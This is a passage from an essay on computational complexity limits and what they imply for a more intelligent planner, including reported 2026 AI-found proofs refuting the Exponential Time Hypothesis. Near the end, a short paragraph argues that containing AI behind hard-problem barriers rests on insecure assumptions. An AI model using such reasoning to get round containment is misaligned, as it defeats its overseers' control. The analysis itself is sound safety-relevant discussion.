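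Human researchers had settled a related question three weeks earlier. Dor Minzer and two colleagues posted their result on 14 September, three days after rumours of OpenAI's proof reached him, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). One consequence is that even when three slots are enough to schedule exams so that no student has two at once, finding a timetable with any fixed number of slots, say a hundred, is NP-hard. This is equivalent to colouring a network so that linked points have different colours, where the points are exams, the links join exams with a student in common, and the colours are slots.

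These results changed the provable limits as follows. Ratios closer to 1 are better, and n is the number of points in the network.

| Problem | Best proven guarantee of an efficient method | NP-hard before September 2026 | NP-hard by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut | 0.878 | Anything above 0.941 | Anything above 0.878 |
| Vertex Cover | 2 | Anything below 1.414 | Any fixed ratio below 2 |
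| Colouring a network that needs three colours | Slightly fewer than n^0.2 colours | 5 colours | Any fixed number of colours |
| MAX-SAT with conditions of any length | 0.797 | Anything above 0.875 | 0.8734 or above |

The last row combines the new proof of Khot's conjecture with the work of Brakensiek and colleagues, who used ChatGPT to find their constructions. Coin tosses do worse on this problem because a condition on a single statement holds only half the time. A better method might still raise the guarantee from 0.797 to about 0.873. For Max-Cut and Vertex Cover, efficient methods have already reached the best possible fixed ratio if P ≠ NP. Until October, that conclusion also depended on Khot's conjecture, which many specialists doubted. Some other approximation results lost support in the same month because they rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*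 (2026) cites a paper on one of these results whose title changed from "ETH-hardness" to "Almost-ETH-hardness".

In *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*, Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026) studied Max-Cut instances in which each transmitter interferes with at most d others. Their method adjusts the random slice according to each transmitter's neighbours and improves the ratio by roughly 1/d. They also proved that no efficient method can gain much more, assuming that Khot's conjecture is true and that some NP problems have no fast randomised algorithms. Raghavendra had expected a larger gain, of about 1/√d. For d = 100, the two gains are about 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

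### Plans, policies and equilibria

Unless P = NP, no efficient method for general planning can guarantee a plan within a fixed factor of the shortest, even when a plan certainly exists. The rota that Bylander's recipe turns into a planning task shows why. With 100 statements and 400 conditions, a possible rota yields a plan of at most 500 steps. We can ensure that a plan always exists by adding a chain of 50,001 actions, each of which makes the next one possible, after which the agent may mark every condition as met. A planner that always came within a factor of 100 of the shortest plan would then return at most 50,000 steps if the rota was possible, and more if it was not. An efficient planner with this guarantee would therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently. A longer chain rules out any other fixed factor in the same way.

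Some planning domains are much easier to approximate. In the blocks world, the simple method of unstacking blocks onto the table first gives a plan at most twice as long as the shortest one, provided it moves only misplaced blocks. It moves each of these blocks at most twice, and any plan must move each at least once.

The same contrast appears when outcomes are uncertain. Efficient methods can find an exactly optimal policy for an agent that always sees the current state. For agents with only partial clues about the state, Christopher Lusena, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk proved in 2001 that, under standard assumptions, efficient methods can't guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best for several versions of the problem. Games between rivals who always see the current state but face chance events are an intermediate case. The OpenAI Math Collection includes algorithms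 for these stochastic games that run in quasipolynomial time, meaning that their running time grows roughly like n raised to a power of log n. This is faster than any polynomial but far slower than c^n.

A natural measure of how far a pair of strategies is from a Nash equilibrium is the most either player could gain by switching. In a game between Ana and Ben with payoffs from 0 to 1, a simple method keeps this error to at most 0.5. Ana starts with any strategy, Ben finds his best reply to it, and Ana finds her best reply to Ben's. Ben then plays his reply, and Ana tosses a coin between her two strategies. Each player's choice is a best reply at least half the time, so neither can gain more than 0.5 on average by switching. Researchers have since lowered this bound to about a third in polynomial time. A quasipolynomial method can reach any fixed error, because each player can get close to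 an equilibrium by mixing only a few strategies, roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number available. That makes approximate equilibria look considerably easier to find than exact ones. However, a nearly stable pair of strategies isn't necessarily profitable for either player, so these errors don't measure how well a strategist would do against a real opponent.

### What the limits imply for a more intelligent planner

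The hardness proofs apply to every efficient method, including those nobody has thought of yet. If P ≠ NP and the Unique Games Conjecture is true, even a superintelligence could not use an efficient method to guarantee more than about 0.878 of the maximum cut on every instance of Max-Cut. These proofs are the strongest support that complexity theory gives the intractability argument, because the usual reply that approximation is good enough fails on many problems. However, they limit only what a planner can guarantee on every instance, and it may do far better on the instances it meets.

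Good efficient methods also limit how much greater intelligence can improve the result on each instance. If coin tosses satisfy 875 conditions out of 1,000, even a perfect planner can satisfy at most about 14 percent more. The Goemans–Williamson method leaves a similar margin on Max-Cut, and a salesman who uses Christofides' method could shorten the tour by at most a third. These bounds hold whether or not P = NP. The claim that much greater intelligence would bring only slightly better results is therefore strongest where approximation is easy. Where approximation is hard, as with maximum clique or general planning, the difference between a poor answer and the best one can be enormous, and the theorems don't rule out that a better heuristic might capture much of it on ordinary instances.

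Whether a shortfall counts as slight also depends on what the planner measures. Suppose that the best channel assignment separates 990 of 1,000 interfering pairs. The arrow method then separates at least 936 on average, which is 95 percent of the best score. But it may leave 64 pairs interfering, while the best assignment leaves only 10. Minimizing the pairs that still interfere, instead of maximizing the pairs separated, turns Max-Cut into Min-UnCut, and the OpenAI Math Collection includes a proof that approximating Min-UnCut within any fixed factor is NP-hard. A planner that settles for a good enough option, which Herbert Simon called satisficing, may not care about the 54 additional interfering pairs, but they could matter more to an air traffic controller than the 936 separated pairs.

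The instances constructed in the proofs are also very unlike ordinary ones. The translation in the Unique Games proof enlarges a 3-SAT instance polynomially, but Xie notes that the polynomial's exponent grows like a tower of powers as the required error shrinks. Such a proof rules out a polynomial-time method that works at every size, but it doesn't show that any instance small enough to store is hard. An older algorithm by Arora, Boaz Barak and Steurer solves unique games in subexponential time, meaning the work grows more slowly than c^n for any c above 1.

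These ratios also don't show how well people plan. The theorems compare efficient methods with the best possible solution, and people may fall well short of both. For example, a manager whose rotas satisfied 800 of 1,000 three-way conditions could do better by making each choice at random.

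## Simple models of what more search yields

The theorems limit what an efficient method can guarantee, but they don't predict how much a planner gains by thinking longer. Simple models of search do predict this gain, which depends heavily on how the values of plans are distributed and how the planner finds plans.

### The best of N random plans

Suppose a manager with 1,000 three-way conditions makes N rotas by tossing coins and keeps the one that meets the most conditions. A random rota meets 875 on average. If the conditions overlap little, the number met roughly follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of about 10.5, so about two-thirds of the rotas meet between 865 and 885 conditions.

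If the quality of plans is normally distributed, the chance that a plan is more than z standard deviations above average shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2). The best of N plans is likely to be near the point where that chance is about 1 in N, which gives z = √(2 ln N). *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) proves that the expected best never exceeds this value, even if the plans are not independent. For realistic numbers of plans, the formula is somewhat too high. It gives 3.7 standard deviations for a thousand independent plans and 5.3 for a million, while the true averages are 3.2 and 4.9.

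Suppose instead that values have a heavy tail, meaning extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. For example, the chance that a plan is worth more than x might fall as 1/x³, so doubling x makes such a plan eight times rarer. The best of N plans is then worth about N^(1/3), the value of x at which 1/x³ equals 1/N. Every thousandfold increase in N multiplies the value of the best plan by ten.

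| Plans tried | Normal values: best plan, in standard deviations above average | Conditions met by the best rota | Heavy-tailed values: best plan, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 875 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 909 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 926 | 155 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.1 | 939 | 1,560 |

Even in the last column, the thousandth plan adds less than the tenth did, but the total gain is substantial. Values with a ceiling are the other extreme. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of a thousand plans averages 99.9, so the next million plans can add only about 0.1 on average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses the classical result that, for most distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three patterns. These examples illustrate all three.

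The gain from more search also depends on what the planner measures. If many factors multiply together to determine a plan's profit, the logarithm of the profit may be normally distributed instead of the profit itself. Modest gains in the logarithm then correspond to large gains in profit. With a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, the best of a thousand plans typically earns about 25 times as much as the median plan, and the best of a million about 130 times as much.

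The model also assumes that the planner can tell which plan is best. If the errors in its estimates vary as much as the plans' true values do, the chosen plan is only about 71 percent as far above average as it would be with perfect estimates. The plan with the highest estimate among a million is then 3.4 standard deviations above average, hardly better than the 3.2 that perfect estimates give with a thousand. Sampling more plans can even lead to a worse choice. Suppose that sound plans' scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while flawed plans' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Among ten plans of each kind, the top sound plan scores 2.5 on average and the top flawed one 2.3. With a thousand of each, the averages are 4.2 and 4.9, so the planner usually picks a flawed plan.

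### Looking ahead in games

A plan in a game has to allow for the opponent's replies, so a program searches a branching tree of positions. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives the average number of moves available in a chess position as about 35. Looking ahead one ply, which is one move by one player, therefore means examining 35 positions, and looking ahead D plies means examining 35^D. A program that can examine B positions reaches a depth of log B / log 35. A thousand times more computation adds 1.9 plies, or about one move for each player, however deep the search already was.

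Alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip much of the search tree and still choose the same move as a full search. Suppose a program choosing White's move has calculated that move A leaves the game level. If the first reply it examines to move B wins White's queen, it can skip Black's other replies, because B is already worse than A.

How much pruning saves depends on the order in which the program examines moves, and in the worst order it saves nothing. If the program always tries the best move first, it examines all 35 moves for one side but only one reply to each, so the tree grows by a factor of 35 every two plies instead of every ply. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved that a search of D plies, for even D, then examines 2 × 35^(D/2) − 1 final positions. Four plies take 2,449 positions instead of 1.5 million, and a thousand times more computation adds 3.9 plies. Judea Pearl showed that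 pruning deepens the search by only about a third if the moves come in random order, so the same increase in computation adds about 2.6 plies.

Ideal pruning reduces the base of the exponential from 35 to about 5.9, the square root of 35. This doubles the depth a search can reach with a given amount of computation, but depth still grows only with the logarithm of computation.

The benefit of searching deeper depends on the position, however. Marsland describes the "horizon effect", in which a program that is bound to lose a piece makes pointless delaying moves until the loss lies beyond the depth it searches. Searching two plies deeper might expose the mistake and save the game, but in a quiet position it might change nothing. Only experiments with real programs can show how much strength a ply adds on average.

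### When to stop thinking

Chess players examine far fewer positions than an exhaustive search would. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon estimated that there are about 10^24 ways to play the next eight moves by each side from a middle-game position. By looking only for lines that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 in each of two positions he tried. A player who searches this way wants a good move and doesn't need to prove that it is the best.

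Simon generalised this into a theory of choice. *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)* (Brown, 2004) traces the idea to Simon's book *Administrative Behavior* (1947). A satisficing planner sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches that level. The level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. A planner who finds good plans more easily may therefore demand better ones, and in a contest a rival's plan can set the level. So satisficing does not imply that better plans are worthless to people who already have adequate ones.

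Simon's example was a house seller who receives offers in sequence. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000 and waiting for another costs $200. If the seller holds an offer of $18,000, the next one has a one-in-five chance of being higher, and would then be higher by $1,000 on average. The expected gain from waiting is therefore $200, which equals the cost, so the seller should take the first offer above $18,000. If waiting cost only $2, the threshold would rise to $19,800. In this model the threshold also equals the seller's average proceeds after costs, so making search a hundred times cheaper raises average proceeds by 10 percent. With the heavy-tailed values described earlier, the same saving would multiply them by ten. Simon doubted that people usually know enough to make such calculations. He thought a real seller starts with a high price and adjusts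 it as offers come in.

Rational metareasoning applies this reasoning to thought itself. A planner should continue only while the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the resources the next computation would use and the harm from delay. In 1952, the statistician I. J. Good had already distinguished rationality that ignores the time and effort of thinking from rationality that takes them into account. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applies the second kind to a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program estimates the probability that her lungs are failing, and above a certain threshold, doctors should put her on a ventilator. More computation makes the estimate more precise, but if her lungs are failing, waiting raises the risk of cardiac arrest. If no plausible result would move the estimate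 across the threshold, more computation has no value.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves a limit on how long a planner should spend simulating its options before choosing one. On average, the best policy performs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. If knowing the outcome of every option would improve a decision by $1,000 on average, and each simulation costs $1, the planner should run at most 1,000 simulations on average. A faster machine makes each simulation cheaper, but no amount of thought about those options can gain more than $1,000 on average. This cap on the gain depends on the stakes of the decision, not on whether the problem is NP-hard, so it can be enormous for a decision about a power grid or a war.

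Stopping as soon as one more computation isn't worth the time it takes tends to end the search too early, because changing a decision often takes several computations. Finding the best sequence of computations is itself intractable, as *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out, though some metareasoning can still be better than none. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) built a program for the board game Othello that chose which positions to explore by estimating the value of exploring them. It soundly beat an alpha-beta program that used the same evaluation function, while examining significantly fewer positions. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) applied the idea to a small language model, training it to choose between answering at once, reasoning briefly and reasoning at length,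 which cut its average response length by 41 percent.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

The Othello result suggests that a better method can replace a lot of computation. A theorem seems to rule this out in general. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A problem here is any assignment of values to a finite set of plans, and the methods are compared after each has evaluated the same number of different plans. On average, then, moving towards better plans works no better than choosing plans at random or moving towards worse ones.

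For example, if there are three plans and each is worth 0 or 1, there are eight possible problems. If a method checks plan A and finds a 1, four of these remain. Plans B and C are each worth 1 in two of those four, so the result doesn't help choose which to check next. The same is true at every later step, and for any number of plans.

Most real problems are not like this. Suppose a plan consists of 100 yes-or-no choices and its value is the number of correct ones. The best of a million random plans gets about 74 right. A hill-climbing search that reverses one choice at a time, and keeps each change that helps, gets all 100 right after evaluating 101 plans. The theorem's average includes this problem and every way of shuffling its values among the 2^100 plans. In almost all the shuffled versions, a plan's value gives no clue to the value of similar plans.

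Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, show that the theorem applies to a narrower set of equally weighted problems if and only if the set contains every shuffled version of each problem in it. Travelling salesman problems fail this test. With 100 cities, 4,950 distances determine the lengths of some 10^155 tours, and a random shuffle of those lengths would almost never match any set of distances. *Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (2025) gives a counterexample for problems whose value is a sum of terms that each depend on two choices, as energy is in the protein design problem. Failing the test is a weak result by itself, because it guarantees only that at least two methods differ by at least one measure.

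Wolpert and Macready agree that the problems people face are not spread evenly over all possibilities, but they warn that this structure helps only a planner whose method fits it. Their theorem does not cover methods that judge partial plans, such as alpha-beta pruning or a route search that abandons any route whose first half is already too long.

Search methods also gain little from structure if it only means that problems have short descriptions. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) gives more weight to problems with short descriptions instead of averaging evenly over all problems. Some methods then do better than others, but only slightly in the long run, because some simple problems are very hard to search. For example, a safe that opens for one combination and gives no sign when a guess is close has a short description, yet nobody can do better than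 trying the combinations. A planner's advantage depends on whether good plans resemble each other, or whether the planner can learn something about a whole plan from its parts.

### More samples and better methods

Where there is structure to exploit, a better method improves the plans a planner considers. In the best-of-N model, if a new method raises the average plan by one standard deviation and leaves the spread unchanged, the expected best also rises by one standard deviation at every N. A planner using the old method would need about four plans to match one from the new method, about 50,000 to match the best of a thousand, and about 250 million to match the best of a million. Making up the difference takes more extra samples at larger N because each added sample raises the expected best by less.

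A method can also help by producing plans that vary more in quality. If its plans are no better on average but their quality has a 50 percent wider spread, the best of a thousand is about as good as the best of a million from the old method. In chess, a program that could reliably narrow 35 moves down to the six worth considering would search about as deep as ideal alpha-beta pruning allows, without using alpha-beta. Marsland warned in 1986 that the methods then available for discarding moves were unreliable because they could discard the move that mattered.

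Sharply diminishing returns therefore require more than a large number of possible plans. In the best-of-N model, they follow if plan values have a thin tail or a ceiling, the payoff is proportional to those values, and every plan comes from the same method. In game trees, they follow if the number of moves to consider at each position stays fixed and each extra ply is worth no more than the last. The intractability argument needs conditions like these to hold for a more intelligent planner, including that it searches faster but no more cleverly. Returns from improving the search method may also diminish if better methods become ever harder to find. A ceiling on plan value, such as the maximum value of a van's load, limits the gains from both better methods and extra samples.

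## How firm the assumptions behind hardness are

Most of the limits described so far depend on unproven conjectures. Generalised chess provably takes exponential time, but the limits on rotas, protein design and channel assignments all assume that P ≠ NP, and many more precise results need stronger assumptions. The theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident in these stronger assumptions, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. In October 2026, AI systems proved one of them, the Unique Games Conjecture, and refuted four others.

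### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P ≠ NP, the base c in the running time c^n might be very close to 1 for 3-SAT. Theorists spent decades lowering it from 2, the value for trying every combination. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) cites a 1985 method by Monien and Speckenmeyer that takes about 1.618^n steps, and later methods reached about 1.31^n. On a machine that runs for one day at a billion steps a second, these improvements raise the largest solvable n from 46 to 66 and then to 118.

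In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that this progress has a limit. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) says that, for some fixed but unspecified c above 1, every method for 3-SAT needs at least c^n steps in the worst case. A stronger version, SETH, concerns conditions that list k statements instead of three. It says that the best possible c approaches 2 as k grows, so for large k no method improves much on trying every combination.

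ETH is a much stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because many running times lie between polynomial and exponential. With 10,000 statements, n^3 is 10^12 steps and 1.3^n is about 10^1139. A method that took 2^√n steps would need about 10^30. Such a method would contradict ETH but not P ≠ NP.

### The refutation

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that ETH is false. Each proof gives an algorithm that takes fewer than c^n steps for every c above 1, once n is large enough. Anthropic's paper, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found an algorithm the same day.

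Both papers give the same running time:

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The exponent is n times the fraction log log n / √(log n), times a constant that the O hides. The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, though extremely slowly. OpenAI's algorithm works for conditions of any fixed length, so it also refutes SETH. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean. OpenAI's proof covers a slightly slower running time, with (log log n)² in place of log log n, which is still fast enough to refute ETH.

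Within about a day, Shiva Kintali posted a simplified version of OpenAI's proof, which combines four ingredients. The first is sparsification, which Impagliazzo and Paturi developed with Francis Zane. It replaces the original list of conditions with a collection of shorter lists, each with a number of conditions proportional to n. The original is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the shorter lists is. The second ingredient ensures that no statement appears in more than a fixed number of conditions. The other two, spectral replacement and rational interpolation, are algebraic. Interpolation reconstructs a function from its values at selected points, just as two points determine a straight line. In rational interpolation, the function is a ratio of two polynomials. The OpenAI and Anthropic algorithms both count the choices that satisfy every condition, so a rota is possible exactly when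 the count is above zero.

A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026) notes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Mazor and Pass credit the main ideas to themselves but used ChatGPT extensively to explore constructions and formalise their sketches.

### Why nobody's timetable got easier

The day after the announcement, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculated how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithm does more than try every combination. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, he reports that the algorithm in the main text tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables (the statements). The version that achieves the stated running time does the same on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions). That number has 39,457 digits, whereas the number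 of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. On any input that a computer could store, OpenAI's algorithm is therefore slower than the method from 1985.

Better engineering might lower Szeider's threshold, but the running time itself offers little saving at ordinary sizes. If the hidden constant is 1, the logarithms are in base 2 and there is no other overhead, the fraction equals 1 at 65,536 statements, so there is no saving over trying every combination. The fraction falls to a half at 10^77 statements, and the formula drops below 1.31^n only above 10^160 statements.

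The refutation also changes how much extra computation helps. With a method that takes 2^n steps, a thousand times more computation always adds 10 to the largest solvable n. Under the new formula, the amount added grows with n, but even at 10^77 statements it is only about 20.

The algorithm also does not speed up every NP-hard problem. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it gives no faster method for the travelling salesman problem, whose best exact methods still take roughly 2^n steps. Translating the problem into 3-SAT produces so many more statements than cities that the saving disappears. Subexponential methods for all of NP would require a far faster 3-SAT algorithm than this one.

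### Conditional limits that lost their support

Theorists valued ETH mainly because so many other results followed from it. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume it or a stronger hypothesis. Refuting a premise doesn't refute the conclusions drawn from it, as Fortnow points out, so each result needs to be examined separately.

One such conclusion was that finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances among n people takes c^n steps for some c above 1. This is now known to be false, because the problem can be translated into 3-SAT with a number of statements proportional to n and then solved with the new algorithm. ETH also implied that, although checking every possible group of a given size k takes about n^k steps, any faster method would still need an exponent that grows in proportion to k. That may still be true, but ETH no longer supports it. The same applies to conclusions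 about some polynomial-time problems, such as SETH's implication that finding the fewest single-letter changes that turn one text of length n into another cannot take much less than n^2 steps.

The new algorithm affected some hardness results for approximate Nash equilibria but not others. In 2015 Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein proved that, if ETH is true, no algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium with a nearly maximal combined payoff much faster than the known quasipolynomial algorithm. The new algorithm contradicts ETH, but almost the same bound would follow if 3-SAT takes about 2^(n^0.99) steps, which nobody has refuted. In 2016 Aviad Rubinstein proved a similar limit for finding any approximate equilibrium, assuming a separate conjecture about the class PPAD that the new algorithm does not contradict.

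Anthropic also refuted two widely believed conjectures about easier problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A known method takes about n^2 steps, and theorists conjectured that no method could lower the exponent. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the length of the shortest route between every two places on a map, and theorists conjectured that the exponent could not fall below 3. The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for shortest paths. If nothing else changed, the new 3SUM exponent would save less than 2 percent of the steps on a list of a billion numbers, and the new shortest paths exponent would save less than 1 percent on a map with a million places.

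Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, published an explanation of why people believed these conjectures in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He had drafted it two years earlier and left it unaltered. For 3SUM, shortest paths and ETH, the main reason was that many people had looked for faster methods and failed. For P ≠ NP, he had a further reason that he found more compelling, namely that 3-SAT can't be easy unless all of NP is. He regretted that no comparable theorem supported the other three. After the refutations he suggested weaker replacements, such as an exponent of at least 1.5 for 3SUM, which he expected to last "at least until AI gives" a method with an exponent of 1.499999.

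### Limits proved in November

On 23 November, a month after refuting ETH, Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s. The proofs establish new lower bounds, which are limits on how fast any method can be. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, about calculations that use only addition and multiplication.

Valiant's conjecture is that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to calculate the permanent of a square table, a quantity that looks almost like the determinant. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both add up products that take one entry from each row and each column, but the determinant gives half of these products a minus sign. If each row stands for a worker, each column for a job, and an entry is 1 when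 the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways to give each worker a different job they can do. The minus signs in the determinant allow much cancellation, and a computer can calculate the determinant in polynomial time.

Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic proved that computing the permanent of an n-by-n table requires at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) operations. The Ω, like the O above, hides a constant. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both proofs compress the calculation and then use diagonalisation, the technique behind the program that does the opposite of what a method predicts it will do.

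Anthropic's bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but slowly. If the hidden constant is 1, the bound is n raised to the cube root of log n. For a table with a million rows, that is about n^2.4 steps, which is close to the n^2 needed to read the entries and far below the roughly 2^n that the best known method takes. The proof therefore leaves nearly as much open at practical sizes as the refutation of ETH did.

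*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^3 steps. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in the late 1960s, later work brought it to about 2.37, and OpenAI reached 2.25 in October. The November proof shows that no method can lower it further. Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the exponent was 2, but he was more surprised that an AI system could prove any lower bound above 2, which he had not expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

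The other result concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method, from the 1960s, takes about N log N steps for N measurements. OpenAI proved that calculations built from linear operations can do it in about N √(log N) steps, but no fewer. For a million measurements, this is at most about 4.5 times faster than the standard method, if constants are ignored. Because the upper and lower bounds match, future discoveries can improve such calculations only by lower-order factors. These limits apply to problems that computers already solve quickly.

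### The status of P versus NP

P versus NP had no public solution on 28 November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) reviewed the question for Axios in *AI's assault on the impossible*. The new 3-SAT algorithm takes far more than polynomial time, so it doesn't contradict P ≠ NP. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP don't settle P versus NP either.

Aaronson has said that he put the probability that P ≠ NP at 97 percent, lowered it to 95 when ETH fell, and raised it to 96 after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. On 25 November he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". But his older post *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* mentions that Dick Lipton, an accomplished complexity theorist, publicly recommended agnosticism on whether P ≠ NP.

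A proof of P ≠ NP would make many hardness results unconditional, including the limits on MAX-3SAT and Max-Cut, but those results would still concern only the worst case. A proof that P = NP might also change little at first, because the polynomial running time could be enormous and the proof might not supply a usable method. Basu and Sabin quote the cryptographer Nicky Mouha, who expects that almost all cryptography would then be breakable in theory but "not necessarily broken in practice".

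### Hardness by design

Cryptographers need problems that are hard in typical cases, not only in the worst case. A cipher would be useless if only one key in a million were hard to find. They also need to create each hard instance together with its solution, so that the owner of a key can read messages that nobody else can. For example, in RSA, a widely used encryption system, a computer picks two large primes, keeps them secret and publishes their product. Multiplying the primes takes an instant, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from a long enough product in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and most theorists doubt that it is NP-hard.

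In 1995 Impagliazzo described five worlds that were consistent with what theorists could prove. Fortnow summarises them in *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (2022):

| World | What is true there |
|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something equally useful |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average |
| Pessiland | People can easily create hard instances, but not hard instances with known solutions |
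| Minicrypt | Some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but public-key encryption is impossible |
| Cryptomania | Two strangers can exchange secrets over an open channel |

Most theorists believe that we live in Cryptomania, but P ≠ NP rules out only Algorithmica. In Heuristica, every NP-hardness theorem could hold and a clever planner could still solve almost every instance it met. The intractability argument therefore also needs typical instances to be hard, as they are in Pessiland, Minicrypt and Cryptomania, and it needs the tasks that planners face to resemble those hard instances.

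Fortnow thinks people are heading for a sixth world, "Optiland", in which computers solve many of the hardest NP problems that arise in practice while encryption stays secure. In a February 2026 talk at Cambridge, he described much of this world as already "coming true" (Fortnow, 2026). Optiland is compatible with Cryptomania, because the instances that businesses need to solve may be very different from the ones that cryptographers construct. One reader commented on Computational Complexity's *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (2021) that the satisfiability instances people care about are easy, while the factoring instances they care about are hard. Another reader cited a satisfiability formula with fewer than 10,000 variables whose solution would break AES, a standard cipher. Most formulas in the competition for satisfiability programs have millions of variables,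 so size alone is a poor measure of difficulty.

Quantum computers threaten RSA, so governments and businesses are replacing it with "post-quantum" systems. Many of these rely on lattice problems, such as finding the lattice point nearest to a given point. Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that solving random instances of one lattice problem is at least as hard as approximately solving the worst case of another. Factoring lacks such a guarantee. However, the approximations are much looser than those known to be NP-hard, so even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that these systems are secure.

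Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists lattice cryptography among the fields where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced new results in September. But Basu and Sabin reported at the end of November that no AI had publicly broken any widely used modern encryption.

Aaronson wrote on 25 November that several reliable sources had made him "virtually certain" that AI companies were withholding at least one major cryptographic result. He was much less confident about what it was, and warned that the details might have been garbled in retelling. Companies would have good reason to withhold such a result, so the lack of a published break is weaker evidence of security than it was when most researchers published what they found. But we can't tell from a rumour this vague which problems have become easier, or by how much.

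### What the episodes imply for a more intelligent system

Even when people had tried for a long time to find a faster method, their failure turned out to be poor evidence for an exact limit. Theorists believed for years that the exponent was 2 for 3SUM and 3 for shortest paths, and that 3-SAT required exponential time. All three beliefs were wrong. Many also expected an exponent of 2 for matrix multiplication, which no method can achieve. Proponents of the intractability argument should therefore not treat the best known method as the best possible one, and critics should not assume that enough intelligence will always find a better one.

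The rougher beliefs have held up much better. 3SUM still takes close to n^2 steps, and every known method for 3-SAT still takes exponential time on the hardest instances of any realistic size. The intractability argument depends on these practical running times, so it loses little by giving up ETH. ETH would have guaranteed that every possible method for 3-SAT, including those of a superintelligence, takes at least c^n steps for some c > 1. Without it, nothing known rules out a method that takes 1.01^n steps at ordinary sizes. For the one-day machine above, such a method would raise the largest solvable n from 118 to more than 3,000.

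The record is also a biased sample. AI companies publish the conjectures their systems settle and rarely list the ones they fail to settle, so the five cases from October don't show how often hardness assumptions fail.

Adams's proposal to contain AI behind barriers made of hard problems depends on the least secure of these assumptions. Such a barrier would need problem instances that are hard on average, at a fixed size, for an opponent that may know methods the barrier's builders don't. No one has proved that any practical cipher meets this requirement. Cryptographers allow for this uncertainty by using longer keys than they need to resist the best known attacks, which protects against modest improvements in method but not against a polynomial-time attack.

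## What solvers achieve on hard problems in practice

Airlines, chip designers and delivery firms face NP-hard problems when they schedule flights, lay out circuits and plan routes. Unlike the instances cryptographers use, these are not made hard on purpose. Companies usually tackle them with a solver, a general program for one class of hard problems. Solvers often do far better than the worst-case theorems guarantee, and nobody fully understands why.

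### Travelling salesman tours

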